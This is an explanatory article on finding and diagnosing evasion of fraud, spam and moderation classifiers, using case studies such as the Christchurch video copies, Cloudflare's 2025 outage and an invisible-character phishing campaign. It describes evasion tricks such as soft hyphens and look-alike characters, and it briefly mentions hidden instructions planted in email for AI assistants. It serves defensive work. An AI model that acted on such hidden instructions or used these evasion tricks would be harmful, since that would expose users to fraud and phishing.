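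## Finding evasion in fraud losses, user reports and appeals

When an attack fools the classifier, the payment gets a low fraud score, the system approves it, and no case reaches an analyst. An OOD alert may not come either. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that fraudsters change their methods while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate payments, and calls the delay before labels arrive a "blind period". The first evidence then comes from the people the attack harms.

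In the illustrative payments example, waiting 30 days for chargebacks would add 30 × $270,000 = $8.1 million in losses. If a complaint led to a fix on day three, the added losses would be $810,000.

### User reports

User reports usually arrive first, sometimes within minutes, but only if somebody notices the problem. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied emails that had passed every automated filter at five companies before an employee reported them. One of the companies, a travel-technology group with more than 20,000 staff, oversees email security for the other four. Together they receive over 60 million emails a month, and their filters stop 17%. Employees report about 14,000 of the rest, and a security expert labels each one malicious, spam or legitimate.

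Only 3.7% of the reported emails were malicious, while 61.3% were spam and 35% were legitimate. An analyst therefore opens about 27 reports for every real attack, even at these companies, which train their staff and run phishing simulations.

From January to October 2024, the experts confirmed 5,181 reported emails as malicious. About half contained no link or other web content. Many of these were opening moves in a fraud, such as a message from a supposed billing department about an overdue payment. Another 1,551 led to a live page with a fake login form. Many phishing sites show security scanners a harmless page, so the researchers built a crawler that passes for a person's browser. They found these techniques, among others:

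| Technique | Reported messages |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare Turnstile, a commercial check that the visitor is human | 943 of 1,267 that sought passwords |
| Google reCAPTCHA, a similar check | 314 of the same 1,267 |
| Blank lines and random text that dilute the suspicious part of the email | at least 270 |
| A slight colour shift across the page, which may defeat visual comparison | 103 |
| A one-time password before the fake login page appears | 47 |
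| A malformed QR code that phones can read but some filters can't | 35 |

Two of three leading email security products missed the links in the malformed QR codes, and both vendors have since fixed this. Phishers also registered their domains a median of about 24 days before sending the email, to get past filters that distrust new domains. The researchers couldn't see inside the commercial filters, so they don't know which trick got any particular message through.

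Of the 1,137 messages that led to copies of the companies' own login pages, 30% led to pages that loaded a logo or background from the real company's servers. A company that checks its web logs for requests for these images from unfamiliar sites may find a fake page before anyone reports it.

The study can't include phishing emails that nobody recognised, and staff may spot a copy of their own login page more easily than other fakes. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how many phishing emails get through. The experts confirmed 1,959 reported phishing emails in October 2023 but an average of 518 a month in 2024. Attackers may have sent fewer, filters may have caught more, or employees may have reported less.

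User reports on online platforms are also incomplete because some users want the forbidden content and won't report it. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found that confirmed user reports at Pinterest correlated only weakly with prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks a policy. Attackers can also file false reports to bury the real ones or to poison the next model's training data.

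### Merchants, reviewers and appeals

Merchants may notice an attack within days, for example when many orders go to one address. But each merchant sees only its own orders, and if the fraudsters spread 3,000 payments evenly over 1,000 shops, each shop gets only three. A merchant also has little reason to question a sale until the chargeback arrives, and a dishonest merchant may be part of the scheme.

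Human reviewers mostly see payments with uncertain scores, but the classifier may score a successful evasion as clearly legitimate. Reviewers are therefore more likely to discover the campaign through its blocked payments. In the example, the classifier blocks 300 of the group's 3,000 daily payments. An analyst who finds a device or delivery address shared by many of the 300 can search for it among the approved payments. How soon an analyst finds such a link depends on how many cases the reviewers can handle.

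Appeals come from people whom the system has blocked, so they can't reveal fraud that it allowed. They are more useful for judging the company's response to evasion. If a company introduces a strict new rule and many more appeals succeed, the rule is probably blocking honest customers. The total number of appeals is less informative because fraudsters appeal too, while many honest customers just pay with another card. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* (Rosen, 2019) gives separate figures for the content that Facebook users appealed and the content that the company restored. A company may also grant an appeal by mistake, and its records then label a fraud as legitimate.

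### Chargebacks and losses that are still maturing

A chargeback is stronger evidence than a complaint, but some cardholders never check their statements, and some dispute purchases they made. Chargebacks can also take well over a month to arrive. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a paper on payment risk, tracks the arrival of fraud labels at 30, 60, 90 and 120 days. Its percentages exclude labels that had not arrived when the researchers collected their data, so they may overstate how complete the record is.

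Missing labels can make a good detector look bad. In a case from *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), only about 17% of the users a detector flagged were known fraudsters. The researchers checked a random sample of 20 of the other 385 about 15 months later and found that the platform had deactivated all 20. Many of the bans came from later fraud cases, so they don't prove that each user was already committing fraud when flagged. Even so, a company that judged this detector by the labels available at the time might have switched it off.

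Uber's *Project RADAR* (2022) describes a system that starts using chargebacks before they have all arrived. Uber pays its drivers and other partners even when it can't collect from the customer, so it tracks both uncollected payments and chargebacks. The loss from one day's orders keeps changing for weeks, as some late payments clear and new disputes come in. Uber calls the loss mature once it has nearly stopped changing.

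RADAR builds an hourly history of activity for each narrow segment of the business. A forecasting model separates the long-term trend from regular patterns, such as busy weekends, and predicts upcoming activity. RADAR treats large departures from the forecast as anomalies and combines dozens of these signals to determine whether an attack is in progress. It then projects the new losses to maturity, based on how past losses developed. If the projected loss is unusually large, RADAR opens a task for an analyst. It also logs smaller anomalies so that staff can check later whether it set the right priorities.

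The same method would work well in the payments example. Suppose that 10% of chargebacks arrive within a week. The affected category normally lets through about 10 frauds a day, so a day's payments would normally produce one chargeback within a week, compared with 271 for a day of the campaign. Dividing 271 by 10% gives a projection of 2,710 frauds, or $271,000. Acting after a week would limit the company's extra loss to about $1.9 million instead of $8.1 million.

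The projection depends on these victims disputing charges as quickly as earlier ones did. If the group uses cards whose owners rarely check their statements, fewer than 10% of the chargebacks will arrive in the first week, so the projection will be too low.

A second part of RADAR searches the fraudulent orders for features that often occur together and turns these combinations into possible blocking rules. It discards rules that would also stop many good trips, and an analyst reviews the rest before they take effect. Most of the rules are short-lived because Uber's general models and rules eventually cover the same pattern. Uber gives no figures for how much sooner RADAR finds attacks or how many of its alerts are false, so its benefit is hard to judge.

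### Copies of the Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. According to the company's account, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), its automatic detection missed the broadcast, which had fewer than 200 views while it was live. The first user report came 29 minutes after the video began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook sped up review of reports about recently ended broadcasts only when the user reported a suicide, and this user had chosen another reason.

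Alerting Facebook through the police was faster than going through the report queue. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, according to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019). By then it had about 4,000 views, and someone had already posted a link to a copy elsewhere.

Facebook stored a hash of the original video, a digital fingerprint that lets a computer recognise visually similar videos. In the first 24 hours, it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after users had posted them. So about one in five of the copies Facebook found had got past the upload checks. The true share was probably higher, because these figures leave out copies that nobody found.

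Some people repeatedly edited the video to defeat the matching. Others filmed a television or recorded their screens, which unintentionally made the copies harder to match. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It also began to match the soundtrack, which could identify a copy even when the picture had changed too much to match.

By 30 September, Facebook had removed 4.5 million items related to the Christchurch attack, 97% of them before anyone reported them, according to RNZ's *Facebook reports removing millions of Christchurch mosque shooting posts* (2019). The 97% covers only content that Facebook removed, so it doesn't measure recall, and copies that stayed online unnoticed didn't lower it. That month, Euronews (2019) reported that NBC News had seen more than a dozen videos of the attack still on Facebook, many of which had been there since the week it happened. Facebook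 told the NZ Herald that it added newly edited versions to its database to stop them from being uploaded again, but this doesn't stop new edits.

Journalists and outside researchers can find what a company's own checks have missed, but they often find it too late to prevent much of the harm. The SPLC, an American civil-rights organisation, studied videos of the attacks in Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo, and found that people posted the most copies of each on the day of the attack or the day after. Outsiders also search for particular kinds of content, so the number they find is a poor measure of how much remains.

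Companies now coordinate more formally in a crisis than in 2019, when Facebook was already sharing hashes through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. GIFCT now runs an incident protocol, under which it alerts its members and the affected government and helps members share hashes. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026) reports that after an attack in Kuching, Malaysia, in October 2026, members added about 826 visually distinct items in 31 hours. After an attack in Rome a month earlier, GIFCT counted about 42 in 23 hours. These counts cover only what members found, so they don't measure how many copies got through. GIFCT has only 44 member companies, so copies can circulate on services outside it.

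Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has drawn a similar lesson about contact with the police. Its *Statement* (2026) on crisis response recommends that online services prepare a crisis protocol and that some of them give law enforcement a dedicated channel. But people are still finding new ways to alter the footage. Tell MAMA, a British group that monitors anti-Muslim hatred, learned of a neo-Nazi account on X that posted a version made to look like a video game in 2025 and 2026.

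### Auditing what the classifier allowed

Complaints and chargebacks depend on a victim noticing something. A company can also look for fraud without waiting for a dispute, by investigating a random sample of the payments it allowed, for instance by contacting the cardholders. Fraud is so rare that the amount found depends heavily on which payments the company samples from.

| Illustrative figures during the campaign | All allowed payments | Affected category |
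|---|---|---|
| Payments allowed per day | 9,974,700 | 52,560 |
| Frauds among them | 4,700 | 2,710 |
| Payments audited | 2,000 | 500 |
| Frauds found, on average | about 1 | about 26 |
| 95% range for the fraud rate | 0.01% to 0.28% | 3.6% to 7.5% |
| Frauds per day in that range | 900 to 28,000 | 1,900 to 3,900 |

The company-wide audit is nearly useless here because it would find 0.4 frauds on average before the campaign and 0.9 during it, so a single fraud in the sample could turn up in either period. In the category, 500 payments would normally contain 0.1 frauds on average, so finding 26 clearly shows that something has changed.

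The ranges in the table are Wilson intervals. If the audit finds a share p̂ of frauds among n payments, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n), works badly for rare events. For one fraud in 2,000, it gives a range that starts below zero.

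An audit that finds no fraud in n payments still puts an upper limit on the fraud rate, about 3/n at 95% confidence. A clean sample of 2,000 payments therefore rules out only rates above 0.15%, or about 15,000 frauds a day. Facebook had the same difficulty with its rarest violations. In the November 2019 report, Rosen said that samples of views often contained too few violations for an estimate, and gave an upper limit of 0.04% of views instead.

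An estimate accurate to within 20% needs roughly 100 violations in the sample, according to Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019), which describes audits of YouTube videos. To find 100 frauds, the payments company would have to audit about 212,000 payments sampled from all its traffic, but only about 1,940 sampled from the affected category.

Weighted sampling lets a company look harder where it expects fraud and still estimate the total. It gives suspicious payments a higher chance of selection and then corrects for this in the arithmetic:

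$$\text{estimated frauds} = \sum_i \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here y_i is 1 if sampled payment i is fraudulent and 0 if it isn't, and π_i is the probability that the payment was sampled. Suppose the company audits 500 payments from the affected category and 1,500 from everywhere else. A payment in the category has a 1 in 105 chance of selection, so each fraud found there counts as 105 frauds. If the audit finds 26, the estimate for the category is about 2,730. Elsewhere the chance is 1 in 6,615. About three audits in four would find no fraud there, and a single discovery would add 6,615 to the total. The combined estimate is right on average, but it would vary widely from day to day.

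Pinterest sets an item's chance of selection by multiplying its views by a risk score from the company's safety models. Dobi and colleagues report that this put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as weighting by views alone. But in their simulation, strengthening the weighting by raising the score to the fourth power made the error range 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few items with very large corrections dominated the result.

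Risk scores can also make the audit miss an evasion campaign. The fraudsters have found payments that the classifier scores low, so an audit that favours high scores will rarely select them. Liu warns that people who break the rules may move to content that is harder for the classifier to detect, and suggests choosing between 10% and 50% of the sample by ordinary random sampling. If 25% is chosen this way, no item's correction can be more than four times what it would be in a purely random sample of the same size. This limits the damage from a misleading score, but the random quarter of a small audit may still contain no campaign payments. The company would do better to weight by evidence that doesn't come from the classifier, such as complaints or early chargebacks in the category.

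The auditors' own mistakes matter most when fraud is rare. Let r be the share of frauds that they recognise and f the share of legitimate payments that they wrongly call fraud. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction for the measured rate m:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

Suppose auditors recognise 90% of frauds and mislabel 0.5% of honest payments as fraud. In the company-wide audit of 2,000, they would label about ten honest payments as fraud and find about one real fraud. In the category, correcting for the same error rates only changes the measured fraud rate from 5.2% to 5.3%.

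Pinterest now uses language models to label its samples, which is about 15 times faster than using human reviewers alone. People check a random subset of the labels each day. When prevalence suddenly rises, the team relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting the increase as real.

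## Telling an attack from ordinary change or a fault

A jump in out-of-distribution (OOD) alerts or early chargebacks may come from an attack, a holiday rush, a new kind of customer or a broken database, and the right response depends on the cause. Retraining the classifier on data from a broken feed builds the fault into the new model, while spending a week looking for a fault during an attack lets the losses continue. It therefore makes sense to start with the checks that take minutes.

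### Checking for a fault

The company can quickly check for an internal cause by rescoring inputs that no attacker can change. It stores, for example, 1,000 old payments with their original scores and runs them through the live system again. If the scores have changed, the cause is inside the company, because the payments are the same. If they haven't, the parser and the model probably work, but a live data feed may still be broken, because the stored payments already include the data that the feed would normally supply.

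The next step is to list what the company changed shortly before the jump, including models, rules, thresholds and database settings, and then to check the data feeds. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain why a shift in a feature isn't enough to identify its cause. Their example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity falls when people listen less, which means more of them are about to leave. It also falls when the system can't match users with their listening records and fills in zeros, even though no more subscribers than usual are about to leave.

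They list six common faults, each of which leaves a trace in records that modern data tools often keep:

- When a field goes missing, more inputs carry a missing-value flag.
- When the system can't match an input with its row in another table, all the features from that table disappear together.
- When a scheduled summary fails to refresh, its age keeps growing.
- When live events arrive late, the gap widens between each decision and the newest event behind it.
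- When a lookup table changes, the same source value produces a different feature.
- When a new version of a calculation goes live, inputs with the old and new version numbers get different values.

Assuming the wrong cause for a shift can give a worse estimate of a model's performance than ignoring the shift. Leest and colleagues estimated a model's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of its alarms that are correct, without current labels. A method that assumes the customers have changed was off by only 0.01 when they had. When the researchers broke a data join instead, that method was off by 0.16, while assuming that nothing had happened was off by 0.09. A method that assumes a pipeline fault was off by 0.05 for the broken join and 0.41 for the change in customers. Evasion would also make the first method inaccurate, because it assumes that payments with the same features are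 as likely to be fraudulent as before.

Finding a fault doesn't rule out an attack, since a large system nearly always has some small fault. If the fault caused the jump, it should explain when the jump began, where it appeared and how big it is. Size is the hardest of these to judge because, as Leest and colleagues point out, losing a whole group of features may do little harm, while a short delay in another can do a lot.

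Some faults look like attacks to users but not to the engineers who run the system. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), a brief error on 24 January 2026 set off so many automatic retries that they overloaded Gmail's spam checks for almost five hours. Users found misclassified messages in their inboxes and warnings that Gmail hadn't scanned some mail for spam, which they could have taken for a wave of spam. Engineers found high error rates and slow responses across the whole system. Evasion normally causes neither, because the classifier still responds at its usual speed and returns a wrong answer without reporting an error.

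### Comparing like with like

If the systems work, the company can compare the features of recent payments with those of an earlier period, which has to include the same kind of day. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) used 92 days of Belgian card payments from spring 2015. For each pair of days, they trained a model to tell one day's payments from the other's. The better the model did, the more the two days differed. The days fell into four groups: working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and weekdays in the school holidays. Easter Monday was grouped with the Sundays, so a company that compared it with the Monday before would find a shift every year. The data covered only purchases in shops, and online payments may vary between days in a different way.

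Looking at counts as well as shares also helps. In the illustrative PSI example, where all the campaign's payments land in one of ten score bins, every bin's share changes, but only one bin's count does. It grows from 5,000 to 8,000, while the other nine stay at 5,000. This suggests that a new group has joined and existing customers are behaving as before. Seasonal change usually affects the counts in many bins and many categories at once.

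A change in one feature can also cause a change in another. The average payment may rise because the company has gained business customers, who always spend more, or because the same customers now spend more. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) describes a method for distinguishing these causes. The method models how each variable depends on its direct causes, swaps these relationships between the current and earlier periods one set at a time, and measures how much of the shift each set explains. An analyst with little time can get a partial answer by comparing payments within one type of customer.

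*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* lists three marks of hostile drift. Only the malicious inputs change, the change depends on the classifier in use, and it makes that classifier perform worse. Confirming that only malicious inputs changed and that the classifier got worse requires some labels, for instance from an audit of the affected category. The change's dependence on the classifier is easier to see once the analyst has a group of suspect payments to follow.

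### Clusters, infrastructure and timing

Analysts can then group the suspect inputs by shared features such as devices, delivery addresses, sender domains or wording. Suppose one day of the campaign leads to 271 chargebacks within a week, and 225 of them came from devices with an unusual combination of settings. If only 0.5% of the category's ordinary payments come from such devices, only one or two of the 271 would be expected to come from them by chance. The analyst can now search the approved payments for the same combination.

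Honest customers share infrastructure too. A university may send all its students' purchases through a few network addresses, and thousands of small shops may use the same checkout software. An analyst who tries a thousand attributes will find some that stand out by chance, so the analyst needs to test the fingerprint on payments that weren't used to find it.

Timing can help distinguish a crowd from a single operator. A campaign may start abruptly and keep to a schedule, but so does a flash sale. The reaction to a defensive change is better evidence. If the company adjusts a rule and the suspect payments change within hours while other payments don't, someone is probably watching the results.

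### Undoing the suspected alteration

The last check tests how the evasion works. The analyst removes the suspected alteration from a copy of each input and scores the copy. Suppose the fraudulent payments all follow a few tiny purchases that make the account look established. The analyst deletes those purchases from the history and recalculates the features. Of 200 suspect payments, 170 now score above the blocking threshold. Deleting similar purchases from the histories of 200 honest payments pushes only six above the threshold.

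Suppose an analyst removes the tiny purchases from the payment histories and scores the payments again. If the fraudulent payments now cross the threshold much more often than the honest ones, that would be good evidence that the tiny purchases were hiding the fraud. If honest payments cross it just as often, the result would show only that the model relies heavily on purchase history. If neither group crosses it, the analyst may have removed the wrong purchases, or the model may never have recognised this kind of fraud.

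*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) applies similar reasoning to whole features. If a shift in certain features caused performance to drop, shifting them back should restore it. When an alteration is hard to reverse, such as a blurred logo, the analyst can instead make the same change to phishing pages that the model already catches and see whether their scores fall.

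| Sign | Attack | Seasonal change | New legitimate behaviour | Internal fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored inputs, scored again | Same scores | Same scores | Same scores | Often different scores |
| Where the change appears | Often a narrow slice | Many slices, as in earlier years | One product, merchant or region | Everything that uses the same feed or software |
| Timing | Abrupt start; shifts when the company responds | Follows the calendar | Often follows a launch or news event | Follows a release or the schedule of an internal job |
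| What the inputs share | Devices, addresses or domains across supposedly unrelated accounts | Little beyond the date | A shop, product or app | The company's own server, table or version number |
| Undoing the suspected cause | Bad inputs score as bad again | Little effect on fraud caught | Little effect on fraud caught | Restoring the old file or feed ends the problem |
| Audits and chargebacks | More fraud among approved inputs | Close to the seasonal norm | Mostly honest | Errors among all kinds of customers |

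Attackers can make some of these signs ambiguous, for instance by starting during the December rush. A fraud campaign may also begin on the same day as a faulty release, and the company should then expect evidence of both.

### The invisible-character phishing campaign

In early 2026, Microsoft researchers were searching customers' email for hidden instructions to AI assistants. They wrote a rule that flagged any email containing a Unicode "tag" character, which most programs don't display but a language model can process.

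The rule kept catching harmless messages that included the flag emoji for England, Scotland or Wales, because those three emojis contain tag characters. After the researchers excluded them, most of the remaining hits came from email-security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers testing the technique. This gave them a low, well-understood baseline against which abuse would stand out.

The rule flagged about 21,000 messages on Sunday 8 February and more than 1.3 million on Monday. Hits had stayed low through the previous working week, so the start of a new one couldn't explain the jump. The researchers read a sample and found no instructions to AI assistants. Someone had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding". The recipient sees the normal word, but a filter that searches for it finds two fragments, and a machine-learning model may split it into pieces that were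 rare in its training data.

The messages offered business loans and credit lines. On that first Monday they came from 148 finance-themed domains, with names such as guardiangrowthfunding and digitalcapitalboost. The names of the 20 busiest domains were combinations of the same 28 words. The busiest domain sent about 30,000 messages, around 2% of the day's hits, so a per-domain limit might have missed the campaign. Together, the finance domains accounted for about 96% of everything the rule flagged.

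Most of the mail went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform, and about 92% of it came from a single range of network addresses. Genuine newsletters also come from that range, so Microsoft advises defenders to use it to measure the campaign, but never as the only reason to block a message.

The campaign also followed a weekly pattern. In the first weeks it sent between 1 and 2.37 million messages each weekday and almost none on Sundays. This suggests scheduled bulk sending, but legitimate marketers also follow the working week, so the pattern was better evidence that the messages were related than that they were malicious. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used* notes that Microsoft gives two dates for the peak, 11 and 26 February. The first comes from a chart that covers only a week on either side of the start, so both may be right.

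According to Microsoft, detection layers that didn't depend on the tag characters flagged over 99% of the messages. These layers included sender reputation checks, spam and phishing classifiers, and software that reads the text from an image of the message, as a person would. ActiveCampaign ran a test much like undoing the alteration. It compared messages containing invisible characters with the same messages without them, and told Microsoft that its moderation system reached the same verdicts on both.

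TNW concludes that the evasion failed. That may be true of Microsoft's filters, but the figures come from Microsoft, which sells the product they describe. Even 1% of the busiest day's messages would be about 23,700, and Microsoft doesn't report how many reached an inbox or how many people lost money. The figures also don't show how well the trick worked on other companies' filters. Stripping invisible characters before classification would defeat the trick.

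By late March the weekday volume had fallen by about 80%, and after 15 May the senders largely stopped using the trick, but the wider campaign continued. TNW reports that the security company Fortra had described the campaign in September 2025, months before the invisible characters appeared. A company that watched only its tag-character rule would have concluded that the campaign started later and ended earlier than it did.

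### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites. One of its classifiers gives each request a bot score, which website owners can use to block automated visitors. The classifier needs a file that lists its features, and Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes to keep up with new bots.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the file then began to return duplicate entries, and the file grew from about 60 features to more than the software's limit of 200. Customers began to see errors at 11:28. On the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that passes requests along, the oversized file caused a crash, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a score of zero, so sites that blocked bots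 also blocked real people.

Staff suspected an attack at first. The database change was still spreading from machine to machine, so each rebuild could produce a good file or a bad one, and the network kept failing and recovering. Prince calls this very unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence, and some staff thought someone was attacking both the page and the network. In the internal chat, they worried that the outage was the latest in a series of huge traffic floods from a botnet called Aisuru.

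By 13:37, just over two hours after the first errors, the team was confident that the file was the trigger. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the search took two and a half hours, which matches the time between the database change and 13:37. At 14:24 engineers stopped producing new files and confirmed that an old one worked. Most services began to recover at 14:30, and the last recovered at 17:06. The published timeline doesn't show how much of the delay came from looking for an attacker.

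Re-scoring stored requests would probably have separated the two explanations within minutes on the older proxy, because an attacker can disguise their own requests but can't make everyone else's score zero. On the newer proxy, a flood of traffic could also have caused errors, so a better check was to put the previous file on a few machines and see whether they recovered. Comparing the two files would have shown the extra entries, and the failures also came and went in step with the five-minute rebuilds.

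A list of recent changes would have helped only if it included database changes. Nobody had released a new model, and people may not expect a permissions change to break a bot classifier. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the company now enforces a global log of changes and rolls out configuration files gradually. If the software can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one. Cloudflare also planned more kill switches, which turn off a feature everywhere at once.

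### Scoping the incident

Once an attack looks likely, the company needs to know when it began, how much got through and who was harmed. It can start by searching its records for the fingerprint from the cluster. Suppose the payments company searches for the unusual device settings and finds that matches jumped 12 days ago. The attackers may have tested their method before that, so the search should include blocked payments and smaller, earlier bursts of matches. It should also use more than one fingerprint, because the same people may have used other methods earlier.

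Over the 12 days, the search finds 30,000 approved payments that match. The company investigates 200 of them at random, and 180 turn out to be fraudulent, which suggests about 27,000 frauds. But the fingerprint misses some. Of the campaign's 270 early chargebacks from one day, 225 match it, or five in six. The estimated total is therefore

$$\frac{30{,}000 \times 0.9}{5/6} = 32{,}400$$

or about $3.2 million at $100 each. Sampling error in the 200 investigations alone gives a range of roughly 30,600 to 33,600. The true uncertainty is larger, because cardholders who dispute charges quickly may not be typical victims.

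Besides the amount that got through, merchants may have to bear the cost of goods they have already shipped. A fault or a hasty response can also hurt honest customers, as Cloudflare's zero scores did. The company should mark as suspect any of the 32,400 payments it can identify, so that nobody trains a model on them as legitimate.

How sure the company must be depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, B the daily loss that a measure would prevent if it is, and C the measure's daily cost, which the company pays either way. On these figures alone, acting is worthwhile when

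$$p > \frac{C}{B}$$

Suppose that an extra identity check in the affected category would stop 80% of the added losses, or $216,000 a day. It would also make 1,000 honest customers a day give up, at a cost of $20 each. The company should add the check once p, the probability of an attack, exceeds about 9%. Closing the category would cost $1 million a day to prevent $270,000 in losses, so it wouldn't be worth it even if an attack were certain.

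Bayes' rule can turn the results of triage into a probability of attack. For each sign, it multiplies the odds of an attack by how often that sign appears in attacks divided by how often it appears otherwise. If one in 20 similar alarms has been an attack, the starting odds are 1 to 19.

| Illustrative evidence, in order | Appears in attacks | Appears otherwise | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
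| The alarm alone | | | 5% |
| Stored payments keep their scores | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Many suspect payments share unusual devices | 70% | 5% | 55% |
| Undoing the alteration raises the scores | 60% | 5% | 94% |

The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, but the last two come from the same cluster of payments, so 94% is probably too high. Most companies don't know these rates well, but they can improve their estimates by recording how each alarm turned out.

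In this example, the shared devices are enough to justify the identity check, and waiting for the last result would only add to the losses. Closing an account needs stronger evidence about that account, because even if the campaign is certainly real, one in ten of the payments that match the fingerprint is legitimate.

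## Hardening input validation

Once a company knows how an evasion works, it may be able to undo the alteration before the classifier scores the input. Many evasions work because the classifier and the person or program that uses the input receive different versions of it. For example, an employee reads "Password" in an email, while the filter receives the same letters with invisible characters between them. The classifier should therefore score what the recipient will read, what the program will run or what the bank will pay.

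### Text with hidden or look-alike characters

Computers store text as numbered characters under a standard called Unicode. Some characters are normally invisible, such as the soft hyphen, which marks where a word may break at the end of a line. Others look alike, such as the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a", which most fonts draw the same way.

Kopriva (2025), in *A phishing with invisible characters in the subject line*, describes an email with the subject "Your Password is About to Expire". The sender had broken up every word with soft hyphens, split the subject into two parts, and written both in Base64, a standard encoding that looks like random letters and digits. Most email programs hide soft hyphens, but Kopriva noticed the subject because it looked odd in Outlook's message list.

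To undo these layers, a filter has to decode both parts, join them and remove the soft hyphens, in that order, before it passes the text to the tokenizer. A tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and gives the model a number for each piece. Suppose the vocabulary contains "password", "as" and the single letters, but no soft hyphen. The dots below stand for the soft hyphens in the real email.

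| Stage | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded only | P·as·sw·o·rd | p, unknown, as, unknown, s, w, unknown, o, unknown, r, d |
| Soft hyphens removed | Password | password |

The first version gives the model 11 tokens that are weak evidence of phishing, while the second gives it one token that appeared in many phishing emails in its training data. Normalisation means converting inputs that mean the same thing to one standard form.

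Unicode's usual conversion for variant characters, NFKC, turns full-width letters into ordinary ones but doesn't change look-alikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а". A filter can handle these with Unicode's published table of confusable characters. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured the effect of look-alikes on a detector of AI-written text that had caught every unaltered sample. Replacing 5% of the characters let 13% of the samples through, and replacing 20% let 41% through. Replacing more than 20% made almost no further difference.

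Converting every look-alike letter to its Latin equivalent would turn ordinary Russian words into nonsense. A safer rule converts letters only in words that mix alphabets, though this will still catch some legitimate text, such as an English brand name with a Russian ending. Invisible characters also have legitimate uses. Persian uses one to separate parts of a word, several Indian scripts use another to choose the form of a letter, and some flag emojis need the tag characters that phishers abused in early 2026. The filter should clean only the classifier's copy of each message, with exceptions for these scripts, and deliver the original unchanged.

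Some tricks use ordinary characters. In 2021 Microsoft described phishing emails with extra letters in a zero-size font, which a filter receives but a reader can't see. Other emails imitated the Microsoft logo with a table of four coloured cells, so there was no image file to inspect. The filter can render such messages as an email program would, then read the words with optical character recognition (OCR). If those words differ from the words in the source, the message may contain hidden text.

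Optical character recognition (OCR) also helps identify logos. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a real phishing page that displayed Facebook's name in capitals and a different font. Image comparison may fail to match that logo, but OCR can still read the name. They recommend combining the two methods, and rescaling and denoising images to weaken the effect of small alterations.

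Too much cleaning can also make a classifier worse. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) added steps to a phishing filter to correct misspellings such as "settlment" and split run-together words such as "apayment". They report that this improved detection, but on later emails the best model's F1 score fell from 86.64% to 84.39%. Its recall rose from 90% to 93%, or about 135 more of the 4,491 phishing emails caught, but it also flagged about 435 more of the 22,458 legitimate ones. Results for the other models were mixed, and nine of the 15 combinations of model and text encoding improved. All the legitimate emails came from one company, Enron, and were more than 20 years old, so the false positive rates may not apply to modern mail.

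Correcting the spelling may also have removed a clue, because bad spelling is common in phishing. Removing soft hyphens may do the same. Microsoft saw their use in email rise steadily and treated an unexplained rise as a sign that attackers had changed their methods. To avoid losing these clues, a company can keep the original message and record what it removed, such as "four soft hyphens inside one word", for the classifier or a separate alert to use.

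### RETVec and its successors

Another approach is to make the model less sensitive to altered spelling. Google's *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the tokenizer with an encoder that has no fixed vocabulary. The encoder takes up to 16 characters of each word and writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits, which makes 384 digits per word. A small neural network then turns these into 256 numbers. The researchers trained the network on words from 157 languages and misspelt copies of them, so that a word and its misspellings produce similar numbers.

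In a comparison of text encoders, RETVec made a classifier harder to evade, although nearly half of the attacks still worked. Each encoder was paired with the same kind of language model, which was trained to sort news articles by topic and then attacked with three programs that alter characters. The attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time against RETVec, compared with 71.3% against SentencePiece and 67.8% against BPE, two common tokenizers.

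Google (2023) announced that RETVec had improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the model's use of Google's AI chips by 83%. The 38% is the share of spam missed by the old model that RETVec caught in an internal test by Bursztein and colleagues. Recall rose by about half a percentage point, at a false positive rate of 0.8%. These figures imply that the old model missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%.

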